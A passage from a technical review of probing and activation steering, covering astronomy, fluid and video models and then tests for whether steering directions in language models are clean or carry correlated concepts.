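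The labels also vary in quality. A simulator gives exact values for every quantity. Astronomers can measure redshift precisely from a galaxy's spectrum, but they infer stellar mass by fitting models of stars to its light. The link between mass and luminosity in a catalogue therefore partly reflects those models.

### Probe directions in AstroPT

Duraphe and colleagues compared probe directions in six versions of AstroPT, which combine three sizes (1, 21 and 100 million parameters) with two training methods. One method trains the network to predict the next patch of an image, and the other trains it to fill in missing patches. The table gives the range of cosines across the six versions.

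| Pair of directions | Cosine | Main reason for the link |
|---|---|---|
| Luminosity and mass | 0.92 to 0.97 | More massive galaxies have more stars |
| Specific star formation rate and mass | −0.73 to −0.36 | Star formation grows more slowly than mass |
| Redshift and mass | 0.46 to 0.60 | The survey misses faint, distant galaxies |
| Mass at fixed luminosity and luminosity | −0.18 to 0.36 | None expected |
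| Mass at fixed luminosity and mass | 0.18 to 0.57 | Both contain mass |

The study compares these directions but does not move representations along them. Still, the cosines between the directions determine how such a move would change the probe readings at the layer of the probes. A step along the mass direction would change the luminosity reading 92 to 97 per cent as much as an equal step along the luminosity direction, and the redshift reading 46 to 60 per cent as much as an equal step along the redshift direction.

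Refitting the probes only on galaxies bright enough for the survey to detect at every distance would help show how much of the overlap with redshift comes from the sample. Even if the cosine stayed the same, the survey could still be responsible, because AstroPT was trained on its data and the model's representations may encode the correlation.

Duraphe and colleagues also looked for a direction for mass at fixed luminosity. They fitted a straight line that predicts the logarithm of mass, log M, from the logarithm of luminosity, ℓ, and trained a probe on the remainder:

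ε = log M − (aℓ + b)

A galaxy with a positive ε is more massive than expected from its luminosity, perhaps because its stars are older. The ε probe explained only a small share of the variation in new galaxies, with an R² of 0.07 to 0.11, compared with 0.35 to 0.53 for luminosity. Its direction was nearly orthogonal to the luminosity direction, especially in the larger models. These results suggest that AstroPT represents mass at fixed luminosity as a distinct factor.

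Part of this near-orthogonality may come from the method. The fitted line makes ε uncorrelated with luminosity in the training data. Ridge weights also depend linearly on the labels, so if all the probes use the same examples and penalty,

w_ε = w_M − a w_ℓ

The new probe is then just the mass probe minus a multiple of the luminosity probe. The probe's ability to predict ε in new galaxies, even if only weakly, is better evidence for a distinct factor.

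A nearly orthogonal direction can still cause a lot of cross-talk when the target response is small. In the largest model trained to predict the next patch, the ε direction has a cosine of 0.22 with the mass direction and −0.18 with the luminosity direction. Raising the mass reading as much as one step along the mass direction does would take 4.5 steps along the ε direction. As a fraction of the effect of one step along the luminosity direction, those 4.5 steps would lower the luminosity reading by 0.80, while the one step along the mass direction would raise it by 0.92. The cross-talk would change sign but hardly shrink. In the largest model trained to fill in missing patches, the same calculation gives cross-talk of 0.95 for the mass direction and 0.25 for the ε direction, so steering along ε there would change the luminosity reading much less for the same change in mass.

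Duraphe and colleagues did intervene in another way, by copying activations between galaxies with similar luminosity but different ε. The reading for ε moved towards that of the source galaxy more often than when they copied between galaxies with the same ε. Copying activations can also carry over any other differences between the two galaxies, so this does not test the probe direction itself.

### Correct physics, sampling effect or error

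A rise in decoded redshift can be correct in some circumstances. For nearby galaxies, luminosity L, apparent brightness F and distance d satisfy

L = 4πd²F

If a move doubles a galaxy's luminosity but the galaxy looks no brighter, it must be √2 (about 1.41) times as far away, and its redshift should rise too. The experimenter therefore needs to decode apparent brightness as well, which is easy in AstroPT. The table shows four possible outcomes of a move that doubles the decoded mass.

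| Luminosity | Apparent brightness | Distance | What the readings describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 2 | × 2 | Same | A galaxy with twice as many stars in the same place: correct physics |
| × 2 | Same | × 1.41 | A possible galaxy, but further away: probably a sampling effect |
| Same | Same | Same | A galaxy with older, dimmer stars: correct if the aim was mass at fixed luminosity |
| × 2 | Same | Same | No possible galaxy: an error |

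When steering one quantity also changes another, the second change is correct physics if a law or definition requires it, given what the experimenter meant to hold fixed. It is a sampling effect if the two quantities are correlated only because of how the data were selected. It is an error if neither physics nor the sample explains it, or if the readings contradict one another.

The size of the change matters as well as its sign. If decoded mass doubles and decoded luminosity rises tenfold, some increase in luminosity is correct, but tenfold is much too large, and the excess is cross-talk.

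### What AION-1 encodes and what it uses

Experiments on another galaxy model show that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to where the network uses a quantity. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) studied AION-1, which was trained on more than 200 million astronomical observations. They kept it frozen and trained a small network on its output to predict redshift. On 13,551 test galaxies, R² was 0.869 when AION-1 received only brightness measurements and 0.931 when it also received images. Images improved predictions most for dusty galaxies and those whose light spreads over a wide area.

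Most of this gain comes from the first of the network's twelve blocks. When Zhang and colleagues swapped each galaxy's image for another's, R² fell to −0.13, which is worse than always guessing the average redshift. Restoring only the first block's original contribution brought R² back to 0.931.

They then trained probes on each of the block's twelve attention heads. Head 1 encoded spatial extent, or how spread out a galaxy's light is, better than any other head, with an R² of 0.767 against 0.643 for the next best. But removing Head 1 lowered the R² for redshift by only about 0.0005. Replacing its output with that of a galaxy with a similar redshift but a very different extent also had almost no effect.

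The model does use spatial extent, though. When Zhang and colleagues replaced every image with a compact spot of the same brightness, R² fell to 0.556. Accuracy fell most for extended galaxies, with an R² of 0.31 in the most extended fifth and 0.67 in the most compact fifth. Blurring the images to make the galaxies look extended reduced accuracy most for the compact ones. If the alterations had only disrupted the model in general, the loss of accuracy would not have depended on the galaxies' true extent in this way. Head 1 is dispensable because the other heads carry much of the same information. A probe on the remaining eleven reached an R² of 0.771.

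Zhang and colleagues also removed the linear direction for spatial extent from the first block's output, so that no linear probe could recover spatial extent from the average over the galaxy's tokens. After the next attention layer, a new probe recovered it with an R² of 0.909. At the end of the network, a redshift probe had an R² of 0.865, compared with 0.918 without erasure and 0.908 after a control erasure with shuffled labels, so the recovery was incomplete. Later layers may similarly counteract a step along a probe direction by rebuilding the original value from information that the step did not change.

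Dust showed the opposite pattern. Head 3 encoded it best, with an R² of only 0.264, but removing Head 3 lowered the R² for redshift by 0.052, most of what the images had added. In the dustiest fifth of the galaxies, the R² for redshift fell from 0.863 to 0.754, slightly below the 0.774 that the model achieved without images. When Head 3 was the only head in the block that could respond to the individual galaxy, R² was still 0.928. Zhang and colleagues tested several ideas about what Head 3 computes, such as a correction for dust in our own galaxy, and found no support for any of them.

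Accurate probes can therefore miss important changes. If moving the representation disturbed whatever Head 3 computes, the readings of dust probes might hardly change while the redshift prediction became much worse. A cross-effect matrix for such a model should include its final predictions as well as probe readings.

### Steering a fluid simulation

In *Physics Steering*, Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025) moved representations in Walrus, a network that predicts how fluids and other physical systems change over time. At the last layer before the output stage, they added the mean difference between representations of flows with vortices and those of smooth flows, then rescaled the result to the original representation's length. Adding this vector produced vortices in a smooth flow, and subtracting it removed vortices from a flow that had them.

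Walrus also predicts pressure and velocity, so other changes are visible, although the results are pictures without scores. A vortex should affect both. In a steady circular flow, pressure p increases with distance r from the centre as

dp/dr = ρv²/r

where ρ is the density of the fluid and v its speed. The pressure is therefore lowest at the centre. When Fear and colleagues added the vortex direction, pressure and velocity changed together in a way that looked consistent with a real vortex.

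When they subtracted it, the pressure pattern inverted. They point out that a weaker vortex should have produced a flatter pattern. A vortex turning the other way would not explain the result either, because v is squared in the formula, so the pressure at the centre is low whichever way the fluid turns. The inverted pressure is therefore an error, and it illustrates a limit of linear steering. If reversing a step simply reverses its effect on pressure, the result cannot follow a law that depends on the square of the speed.

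Averaging the direction over all positions in the flow removed the inversion and made the results look more natural, but the vortices were smaller and less well formed, even with a larger step. A flow that was close to forming a vortex needed only a small step, while one far from it needed a step so large that the pressure and velocity fields became unphysical.

A direction for diffusion had a less obvious side effect. Fear and colleagues derived the direction from simulations with the same viscosity but different rates of spread for a tracer, a substance that marks the flow as dye would. Adding the direction blurred the tracer's boundaries, as intended, but also smoothed the velocity field and widened the regions of low pressure. A tracer normally drifts with the flow without affecting it, so faster diffusion should leave velocity and pressure unchanged. The extra smoothing resembles an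 increase in viscosity and is probably cross-talk, although Fear and colleagues count the smoother gradients among the encouraging results.

The vortex direction may also include part of the difference between more and less viscous flows, because of how the simulations were chosen. Four of the ten smooth-flow simulations had the highest Reynolds number in the set (a measure of a fluid's inertia relative to its viscosity), but only three of the 18 simulations with vortices did. A balanced selection would avoid this problem.

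Sometimes a further simulation could settle whether a change is correct. Fear and colleagues derived a direction for simulation speed from the same flow recorded at two frame rates. When they applied it to a different fluid, shock fronts advanced faster, but rotating features also appeared along one of them. These features could be cross-talk from vortices in the original flow, or they could be correct, because a simulation that is further along has had more time to develop rotation. The second explanation is more likely if the same features appear in a later frame of the unsteered simulation.

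### Steering the direction of motion in video

Experimenters can check the effect of steering a video-generating model by tracking an object on screen. In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) trained ridge probes on three such models, using simulated clips in which they knew every speed, direction and mass. They then tried to make a ball roll right in 52 clips in which it would otherwise roll left. They used a separate steering vector for each position in the video, and during the first quarter of generation they turned each representation about a quarter of the way towards the vector for its position.

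| Outcome | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolls right after steering right | 45% | 35% | 31% |
| Rolls right after a prompt asks for it | 30% | 2% | 4% |
| Rolls right after steering left | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Still rolls left after steering left | 77% | 50% | 33% |

Steering in the reversed direction never made the ball roll right, so general disturbance alone is unlikely to explain why steering along the probe direction did. But the disturbance was considerable, as the last row shows. Steering left should have kept every ball rolling left, yet in 23 to 67 per cent of the clips the tracking software could no longer classify the motion as left or right. Some of the clips in which the ball did not turn right may have degraded in the same way, but the share that did turn does not show how many.

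A single direction averaged over all positions did not work. The ball occupies only a few positions, so in one comparison averaging kept only about 3 per cent of the squared length of the separate vectors. Larger steps smeared or shifted the whole picture before the ball changed course. This cross-talk came from applying the ball's motion direction to the background.

Kneifl and colleagues did not test whether the steered ball kept its speed and size, as it should. Radius and mass, however, would have to change together. All the balls in their simulations have the same density, because otherwise nobody could infer mass from a video, so a step that increases the decoded radius by 10 per cent should increase the decoded mass by 33 per cent. That is correct physics within these simulations, but for real balls, some of which are hollow, the same change would be a sampling effect.

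The units of a probe can also change with the scene. When Kneifl and colleagues applied their probes to scenes with a different floor, object, number of balls or camera angle, the median R² was only 0.16, but the readings still had a median correlation of 0.90 with the true values. The new scenes mainly changed the scale and offset of the readings. A one-unit increase in decoded speed may therefore correspond to different physical changes in different scenes, so anyone comparing cross-talk between scenes should recalibrate the probes first.

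In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) steered the representation of motion direction in V-JEPA 2, a network that analyses video but does not generate it. Each of their probes predicts the sine and cosine of the angle at which a ball moves. After fitting one probe, they removed its directions from the representations, fitted another to what remained, and repeated this many times. They then adjusted the representations along all these directions until the probes' predictions matched a target of 90 degrees.

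They checked the result with a held-out probe, fitted only on a separate set of clips. The average error between its output and the target fell from 82.9 to 11.9 degrees when they steered with 20 probes, but stayed above 50 degrees with one to five. A single probe's directions therefore captured only a small part of what the held-out probe measured. Because the held-out probe was at the same layer as the steering, the result still depends on how much its weights overlap with the steering directions. It does not show that later layers used the change.

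Motion direction is also an example in which one reading must change for another to be correct. The sine and cosine of an angle satisfy

sin²θ + cos²θ = 1

A ball moving at 0 degrees has a sine of 0 and a cosine of 1. To change its direction to 90 degrees, a step has to raise the sine to 1 and lower the cosine to 0. If the step raises only the sine, both values are 1, which no angle can produce, and the angle computed from them is 45 degrees. A direction that changed only the sine would therefore have no cross-talk, but it would give the wrong angle.

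### When flip rates reflect the starting verdicts

A large effect on a probe's classifications can reveal very little about steering. In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, Alam (2026) trained a probe to recognise physically impossible videos, such as ones where an object disappears behind a screen. The probe was 70 per cent accurate at its best layer of VideoMAE, another network that analyses video. Adding the concept vector for "impossible" changed the probe's classification of 25 per cent of the test videos, and subtracting it changed 75 per cent.

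Subtracting the vector flipped about three times as many verdicts as adding it because the probe classified about 54 of the 72 videos as impossible before steering. Subtraction flipped all of those to possible, and addition flipped the other 18 to impossible. Neither move had any more videos to flip, which is why the rates stayed the same for step sizes from 5 to 20. Alam also attributes the asymmetry to the probe's initial bias. Each true class had 36 videos, so the probe would have been right exactly half the time after either move.

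A large enough step at the probe's own layer guarantees this result, because it changes every reading by α||w||. Alam also added the vector at each other layer. The flip rate was 0.25 for layers 0 to 5 and zero for layers 6 to 11. The probe read layer 5, and a change at a later layer cannot affect an earlier one, so the same pattern would appear for any concept that the probe read there. Alam nevertheless takes the pattern as evidence that the relevant representation of physics is at layer 5 or earlier. Unlike the flip rate, the average change in the probe's log-odds would at least not depend on the starting verdicts, and a readout after the last steered layer would allow a fair comparison between layers.

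### Editing a simulated world

*When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026) uses a stricter test, comparing the model's whole output with a simulator's after the same edit. In the simulated world, Rayworld, two discs move at constant velocity across a flat space. An observer sees them as a single line of 128 pixels, and a network learns to predict the next line from the earlier ones. Each edit moves one disc to a random position and leaves the other disc and both velocities unchanged. The simulator then computes what the observer should see next.

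The comparison can distinguish correct side effects from mistakes, whereas a simple measure of cross-talk would count both as mistakes. For example, a disc that moves closer covers more pixels and may hide the other disc, which should then disappear from the picture even though its position has not changed.

Probes could decode the positions and velocities well, so Brodjian and colleagues used them to make the edits. Their linear method combines the probes for all eight numbers, two coordinates of position and two of velocity for each disc, in a matrix W:

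h* = h + αW⁺(s* − ŝ)

Here ŝ contains the decoded values, s* the target values, and W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, which gives the smallest step that produces the required changes. With α = 1, the probes for the moved disc's position reach their targets at the layer where the step is applied, and the other six probes also give their correct values there. But the step did not make the model predict the right picture. Following the gradient of a nonlinear probe over many small steps did not work either.

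Brodjian and colleagues did succeed with an inverse map, a function that learns to predict the representation from the simulator's eight numbers. To make an edit, they give it the new numbers and replace the representation at one layer with its prediction. This worked even though the predictions matched the model's actual representations poorly.

The likely reason is that the network builds a picture of the next frame, apparently by shifting the recent frames and gradually refining the result, and does not use the discs' positions as such. The positions can be decoded from that picture, but moving the representation along the position probes does not change the picture to match. The inverse map seems to succeed because it approximates the partly finished picture. Consistent with this, steering worked better when the probes predicted categories instead of continuous positions, and best when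 the categories described each disc's width and sideways position as the observer sees them.

Experiments with the board game Othello gave a different result. A network trained on Othello moves appears to compute the state of the board partway through its layers, and steering along probes for the board can change the network's predictions. Brodjian and colleagues then trained networks on simpler versions of the game. The board remained easy to decode, but each simplification made steering less successful. In one version, steering became much less effective even though the next move still depended on the whole board.

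The inverse map overwrites the representation, so it discards anything that its inputs do not describe. It loses little in Rayworld, where eight numbers describe almost everything that changes. But mass and redshift describe only a small part of a galaxy image, so an inverse map from those two numbers would tend to replace the galaxy's shape, dust and orientation with values typical of the sample.

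## Which tests separate a clean concept direction from a correlated one?

Moving a representation along a direction can change the concept's readout even if the direction isn't clean. The readout may change by arithmetic alone, because it is computed from the same direction. The move may also disturb the network in a general way, or the direction may partly represent a correlated concept. No single test rules out all three explanations. The table lists the main tests and, for each, the result that would count against the direction.

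| Rival explanation | Test | Result that counts against the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Use held-out probes, later layers and the output as readouts | Only the original probe's reading changes |
| General disturbance | Compare with random directions that have the same side effect | Random directions change the readout as much |
| General disturbance | Reverse the step | Both steps change the readout the same way |
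| The fitting procedure | Repeat the fit with shuffled labels | Directions unlike the real one work as well |
| A correlated concept | Test on examples where the two concepts disagree | The effect follows the other concept |
| A correlated concept | Refit on the part of the concept that the other cannot predict | The effect disappears |
| The network does not use the concept | Erase the concept | The output stays the same, although later layers have not rebuilt the concept |

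### Arithmetic

Moving a representation along a probe's direction always changes that probe's score at the same layer, so the change is not evidence that the direction is clean. A held-out probe at that layer is a better measure because it does not share the chance features of the original fit, but only later layers and the network's output can show how the network responds.

Researchers also have to choose the layer and step size before the final test, because the setting that scores best out of many probably owes part of its score to luck. Raj divides the questions for each behaviour into three sets, one to compute the direction, one to choose the settings and one for the final test. The 109 chosen settings shifted the probability of the intended answer by an average of 0.125 in the second set and 0.124 in the third, so selection had hardly inflated the effect.

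These were multiple-choice questions, and a direction can pass such a test but fail in free-form answers. In free-form answers, steering away from flattery lowered a judge model's flattery rating from 2.29 out of 4 to 1.35, and steering towards it raised the rating to 2.77, as intended. But steering towards refusal slightly lowered the refusal rating, from 2.62 to 2.51, and steering either towards or away from hallucination raised the hallucination rating from 1.86 to about 2.08.

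### General disturbance

Random directions show how much any push of similar strength would change the readout. In Raj's final test, their average effect was between −0.001 and 0.014 in every model, compared with an overall average of 0.124 for the real directions. But random directions can raise the score in some cases and lower it in others, and these changes cancel in the average. Counting how often the real direction has a larger effect than nearly all its controls is more informative. Its effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile for equally long random directions in 105 of the 109 settings. When Raj matched the random directions by side effect instead of length, the count was 92, and for directions from shuffled labels it was 79. Each percentile is approximate because it comes from only 20 controls.

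It is fairer to compare directions at strengths that cause equal side effects, as Sadeghi and Becker do for reading and steering directions, than at equal vector lengths. The usual measure of side effects is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far steering shifts the model's word probabilities on unrelated text. It can still miss damage elsewhere. Raj chose some settings to keep losses on three general tests within 3 percentage points, yet accuracy on a set of maths problems fell by an average of 10 points, though only 14 of the 56 individual falls were statistically significant.

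Shuffled labels are a stricter control than random directions, but in *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) measured a weakness in them. They steered Qwen3-14B with a mean-difference direction meant to stop it from agreeing with mistaken users. The direction raised the score for the intended answer by 4.23. They compared it with three kinds of control, 320 of each, all with nearly the same KL divergence.

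| Control | 95th percentile of the effect | Stronger than the real direction | Cosine of at least 0.5 with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Random mixtures of the eight directions in which representations vary most | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 8% |
| Directions from shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25% |

The four controls that beat the real direction all had a cosine above 0.80 with it, so they were close to being copies. To see why this happens, let d_i be the difference between the two representations in pair i. The real direction is the average of the d_i. Shuffling reverses the sign of each d_i at random before averaging. If all the differences were identical, every shuffled direction would be either the real direction or its exact reverse. More generally, the standard deviation of the cosine is approximately

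A = rms(d_i · u) / rms(||d_i||)

where u is the real direction scaled to length one and rms is the root mean square over pairs. The number of pairs cancels out, so collecting more does not solve the problem. Here A was 0.61 and the measured standard deviation was 0.58. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting A and the cosines along with the result. Reversing exactly half the pairs also helps, because the part that all the differences share then cancels.

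The last control reverses the step, as in the experiment with rolling balls. In Qwen3-14B, the reversed step lowered the score by 3.90, so most of the effect depended on the direction's sign.

A direction for a correlated concept would pass all these tests. A formality direction that is partly a politeness direction will still beat random directions and have the opposite effect when reversed. Wu and colleagues add a control concept to catch some of these cases. A direction for Paris must raise the log-probability of Paris relative to the control, the control's direction must lower that relative log-probability, and random directions must do neither. If the control were London, a direction that merely promoted cities would raise the probability of both words and fail the test.

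### Examples where the concepts disagree

The most direct test for correlation uses examples in which the concept and its correlate predict different results. Luo and colleagues tested whether their direction made a model correct mistakes or simply contradict the user. They wrote two mirrored prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user is wrong and one in which the user is right. A direction for factual correction should improve the model's response to the first prompt without harming its response to the second.

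One experiment steered Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite and scored their answers in two ways. When the user was wrong, steering raised the correct answer's score in all four combinations of model and scoring method. When the user was right, it lowered that score in three of the four, which suggests that the direction partly represented disagreement with the user. Testing only with mistaken users would have missed this.

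The results for both models changed when three people rated free-form answers. DeepSeek had failed with both earlier scoring methods, but in these ratings steering made it state the correct fact to mistaken users 17 percentage points more often, without a loss when the user was right. Qwen had passed with one of the earlier methods but improved by only 2 points here. Researchers should therefore choose their main measure before they see the results.

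The letter of a multiple-choice answer can also correlate with the concept. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, computed mean-difference directions from questions about social norms in which A always meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". They then reassigned the letters in the test questions and kept the directions fixed. A direction towards "expected" should favour whichever letter now stands for "expected" if it represents the meaning, but should still favour C if it represents the letter.

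The effect of steering depended mostly on the answer's letter rather than its meaning. With the original assignment, steering raised the log-probability of the target answer, relative to the alternative, by 4.63. Under the five other assignments, the original letter still gained 3.0 to 4.1, while the change for the intended meaning ranged from −1.0 to 2.2. On Social Chemistry 101, another dataset of moral judgements, the effect depended more on the meaning, so not every such direction has this problem. Assigning the letters at random when collecting the training examples would prevent the correlation.

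### The Answer-Basin study

The clearest reversal so far comes from *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), where a vector built to favour correct answers favoured wrong ones. The paper starts from the idea that a direction for correctness may instead track how probable the model already finds an answer, since models tend to give correct answers a higher probability. It defines an answer basin as all the continuations that lead to the same answer, and the basin's mass as their total probability. If a model reaches the answer 12 in 70 of 100 attempts, whatever the wording, the mass of that answer is about 0.7.

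Yu and colleagues tested steering in the language model Gemma-3-4B-PT with two sets of multiple-choice questions, BBQ on social bias and SafetyBench on safety. They built the steering vector by subtracting the average representation of wrong answers from that of correct ones, using only questions where the correct answer was more probable (100 from BBQ and 300 from SafetyBench). They then added at most a tenth of this vector at one layer and measured the change in each answer's log-probability per token.

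Each vector was tested on two groups of questions, with 100 questions per group for BBQ and 300 for SafetyBench. In one group the correct answer was initially more probable, and in the other the wrong answer was. On both datasets, the initially more probable answer gained more than the other in each group, although the vector was the same.

Yu and colleagues found that probes gave similar results in four models, Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters and Gemma-3 with 4 and 12 billion. They trained some probes only on pairs of wrong answers, to identify the more probable one. Depending on the model, these probes chose the correct answer on 70 to 83 per cent of four-choice science questions. Choosing the answer text with the highest average log-probability per token was correct on 50 to 65 per cent. Success at picking correct answers is therefore weak evidence that a probe has learned correctness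 itself.

The steering vector came only from questions where the correct answer was also the more probable one, so it could not have separated correctness from probability. A vector from a balanced set might behave differently. The model may also believe the wrong answer on many of the questions where it finds that answer more probable. A direction for what the model believes is correct would then produce the same reversal under steering. The test is therefore evidence against a direction for actual correctness, but it cannot distinguish belief from probability.

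An experiment by Yu and colleagues suggests that a probe can learn more than how probable an answer is. They trained one probe on maths problems where the correct answer was the most probable and another on problems where it was the least probable. On 188 new problems, the first picked a correct solution 79 per cent of the time and the second 71 per cent. If the second probe had learned only to prefer improbable answers, it would probably have done much worse.

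The study also covers only concepts that are properties of candidate answers, such as correctness, safety and bias. The model gives every candidate answer a probability, which can correlate with these concepts. The sadness of a story and the mass of a galaxy are not properties of candidate answers, so the study does not show that directions for them follow the model's answer probabilities.

### Refitting on what the correlate cannot predict

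Another test is to refit the direction on the part of the concept that its correlate cannot predict, as Duraphe and colleagues did for mass at fixed luminosity. With standardised labels z_A and z_B and a correlation of ρ, that part is

e = z_A − ρz_B

As in joint regression, the resulting pattern points along a, the network's own direction for A, without the ρb term. If the original direction changes readout A but the new one does not, the original probably did so through B. Like joint regression, the test becomes less precise as the correlation grows, and it cannot correct for an unlabelled correlate.

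### Why matching behaviour does not identify one direction

A direction that passes these tests may not be the only one that does. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove a version of this for small steps. Let J here be the Jacobian from the representation to the model's output scores, so that a step αv changes the scores by approximately αJv. If there is a vector u for which Ju = 0, then

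J(v + βu) = Jv

for every number β, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect. Suppose the output depends only on the first of two numbers, so J = [1, 0]. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 5) then steer the model identically, although their cosine is only 0.2.

The theorem has three stated assumptions. The network must be smooth enough for derivatives to exist almost everywhere, the prompts must be varied enough for different degrees of a trait to produce different representations, and J must not be zero. The proof also requires that J map at least one nonzero direction to zero. J varies by prompt, so two vectors are fully equivalent only if J maps the same nonzero direction to zero on every prompt.

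The evidence for directions that don't affect the output is indirect. Venkatesh and Kurapath found that representations varied noticeably along only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions in a Llama model and 116 to 139 of 2,048 in a Qwen model. But they used 200 prompts, which would limit the count to 199 if each prompt contributed one representation. The count also measures how representations vary, not how changing them affects the output, and they acknowledge that they did not verify a link between the two.

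The main experiment steered Llama and Qwen towards five traits, such as formality and politeness, then added a random vector of length one at right angles to the steering vector. Classifiers scored the trait in the resulting text. The mean difference, expressed as Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation), was 0.119 in Llama and 0.131 in Qwen. By convention, values below 0.2 are negligible.

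However, a vector of length one may be short compared with the steering vector. In a separate test, the added vector was as long as the steering vector, and it changed the model's next-word scores by 54 to 84 per cent as much as steering did in Llama and by 85 to 105 per cent as much in Qwen. The outputs were therefore far from identical, even though the trait scores in the main experiment hardly differed.

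Other evidence supports the weaker claim that quite different directions can steer a behaviour about equally well. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, control directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the real direction had 73 per cent of its effect on average. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared vectors from seven types of prompt and found that they pointed in different directions but performed similarly.

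Matching behaviour therefore shows that a direction works, but not that it is the network's own representation of the concept. Directions with the same target response can also differ in cross-talk, which is how much they change other concepts. In the example with J = [1, 0], steps of (1, 5) and (1, 0) produce the same target response, but a probe for the second number at the layer where the step is made would change by 5 after the first step and by 0 after the second.

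### Erasing the concept

Adding a vector tests whether a change in the representation is enough to change the output. Erasure tests whether the network needs the information that is already there. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes everything that a linear probe could use to predict a concept, while changing the representation as little as possible on average. For a single concept it computes

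h′ = h − p wᵀ(h − h̄) / (wᵀp)

where w is the best linear filter, p is the corresponding pattern and h̄ is the average representation. It thus uses the filter to measure the concept and removes that amount along the pattern. In the brain-imaging example, where h = (s + n, n), the filter is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0). Erasing the signal s leaves (n, n), with the heartbeat n intact.

If erasing a concept makes the output worse, but a control erasure with shuffled labels does not, the network probably used something that the erasure removed, though not necessarily the named concept. Suppose h = (z_A, z_B) and the two concepts have a correlation of ρ. Erasing A gives (0, z_B − ρz_A), which also removes the part of B that A predicts. Erasing A could therefore worsen the output of a network that relies only on B.

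An unchanged output may also mean that the network doesn't use the concept, or that the concept survives in a nonlinear code that linear erasure misses or in copies in other tokens. Later layers can also rebuild the concept, as AION-1 did with the spatial extent of galaxies. Researchers can check for recovery by fitting new probes at later layers after the erasure, and can repeat the erasure at every layer if those probes still find the concept. An unchanged output is evidence against the direction only if the concept stays erased.

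### Steering where the output layer cannot decode the answer

Steering may work even when a concept cannot be decoded. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied function vectors, which make a language model perform a task such as naming the capital of a country. Each vector is the average representation after prompts with correct examples of the task minus the average after prompts with incorrect ones. Nadaf compared steering with the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to representations from earlier layers, to check whether the correct answer is among the ten highest-scoring tokens.

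The study covered 12 tasks in each of six models, or 72 combinations, and counted an accuracy above 10 per cent as success. Steering and the logit lens both succeeded in 58 combinations. Steering alone succeeded in ten, where the logit lens failed at every layer, and the logit lens alone succeeded in three. On the capitals task in Llama-3.1-8B, steering reached 88 per cent accuracy and the logit lens at most 6 per cent.

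The comparison somewhat favours steering. A steered answer counted as correct if the right word appeared anywhere within several tokens, while the logit lens was scored on the word's first token. Nadaf also did not train probes, which might have detected the answer where the logit lens did not.

The result also limits Billa's method, which predicts where steering will work by passing the vector directly through the output weights. Many of Nadaf's vectors favoured unrelated tokens by this measure, even when steering was more than 90 per cent accurate. They worked best in early layers, where this calculation is least reliable. Failing this check is therefore not enough to reject a direction without testing the output.

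### A worked protocol for two correlated concepts

Suppose a researcher wants a formality direction for a language model that answers emails. Of the 8,000 labelled emails, half are formal and half informal, and half are polite and half rude. Formality and politeness are correlated at 0.7, so only 600 emails are formal but rude, and another 600 are informal but polite. The two properties can vary independently, so moving along a clean formality direction should leave politeness unchanged.

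The first step is to divide the emails so that no email serves two purposes.

| Purpose | Formal, polite | Formal, rude | Informal, polite | Informal, rude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute the directions | 1,700 | 300 | 300 | 1,700 |
| Fit held-out probes | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Choose the layer and step size | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Final test | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The first set keeps the correlation of 0.7 so that its effect on the directions is visible. The other sets are balanced because otherwise the held-out politeness probe could partly detect formality and falsely indicate cross-talk.

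The rest of the procedure has five steps:

1. Compute three formality directions: the probe's weights, the mean difference, and the direction refitted on the part of formality that politeness cannot predict. Compute a refitted politeness direction in the same way.
2. Prepare the controls: the reversed directions, 200 random directions along which real representations vary about as much as along the real one, and 200 directions from shuffled labels. For the shuffled labels, switch exactly half the formality labels in each group and report the cosines with the real direction.
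3. On the third set, choose a layer and find the step size at which each direction, including the controls, produces a KL divergence of 0.1 on neutral text. Also include steps half as long, to see whether the response bends.
4. Fix all these choices, along with the largest change in politeness that would still count as negligible, here 0.10 standard deviations.
5. Run the final test. Read formality and politeness with the held-out probes at the layer of the move and at a later layer, and have people who do not know which direction was used rate the model's replies.

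The following cross-effect matrix uses invented numbers. It shows the changes in the human ratings, in standard deviations of the ratings for unsteered replies.

| Direction | Formality | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the formality probe | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Mean difference for formality | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Refitted formality direction | 0.74 | 0.04 |
| Refitted formality direction, reversed | −0.70 | −0.03 |
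| Refitted politeness direction | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Random directions, middle 95 per cent | −0.12 to 0.13 | −0.10 to 0.12 |

Politeness rises by 0.68 for each unit of formality when the representation moves along the mean difference, close to the 0.7 that the correlation alone would produce. Refitting removes nearly all of this change in politeness and keeps most of the change in formality. Moving along the probe's weights gives results between these two.

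A small average change in politeness is not enough to call the refitted direction clean, because the estimate could be imprecise. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 0.5, the 400 test emails would give a 95 per cent interval of about −0.01 to 0.09, which is within the chosen limit of 0.10. The researcher should also check the four groups separately, because a rise in one can cancel a fall in another. Each group has only 100 emails, so its interval would be about twice as wide, and a firm verdict on every group would need more emails.

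Other results would support different verdicts:

| Result | Verdict |
|---|---|
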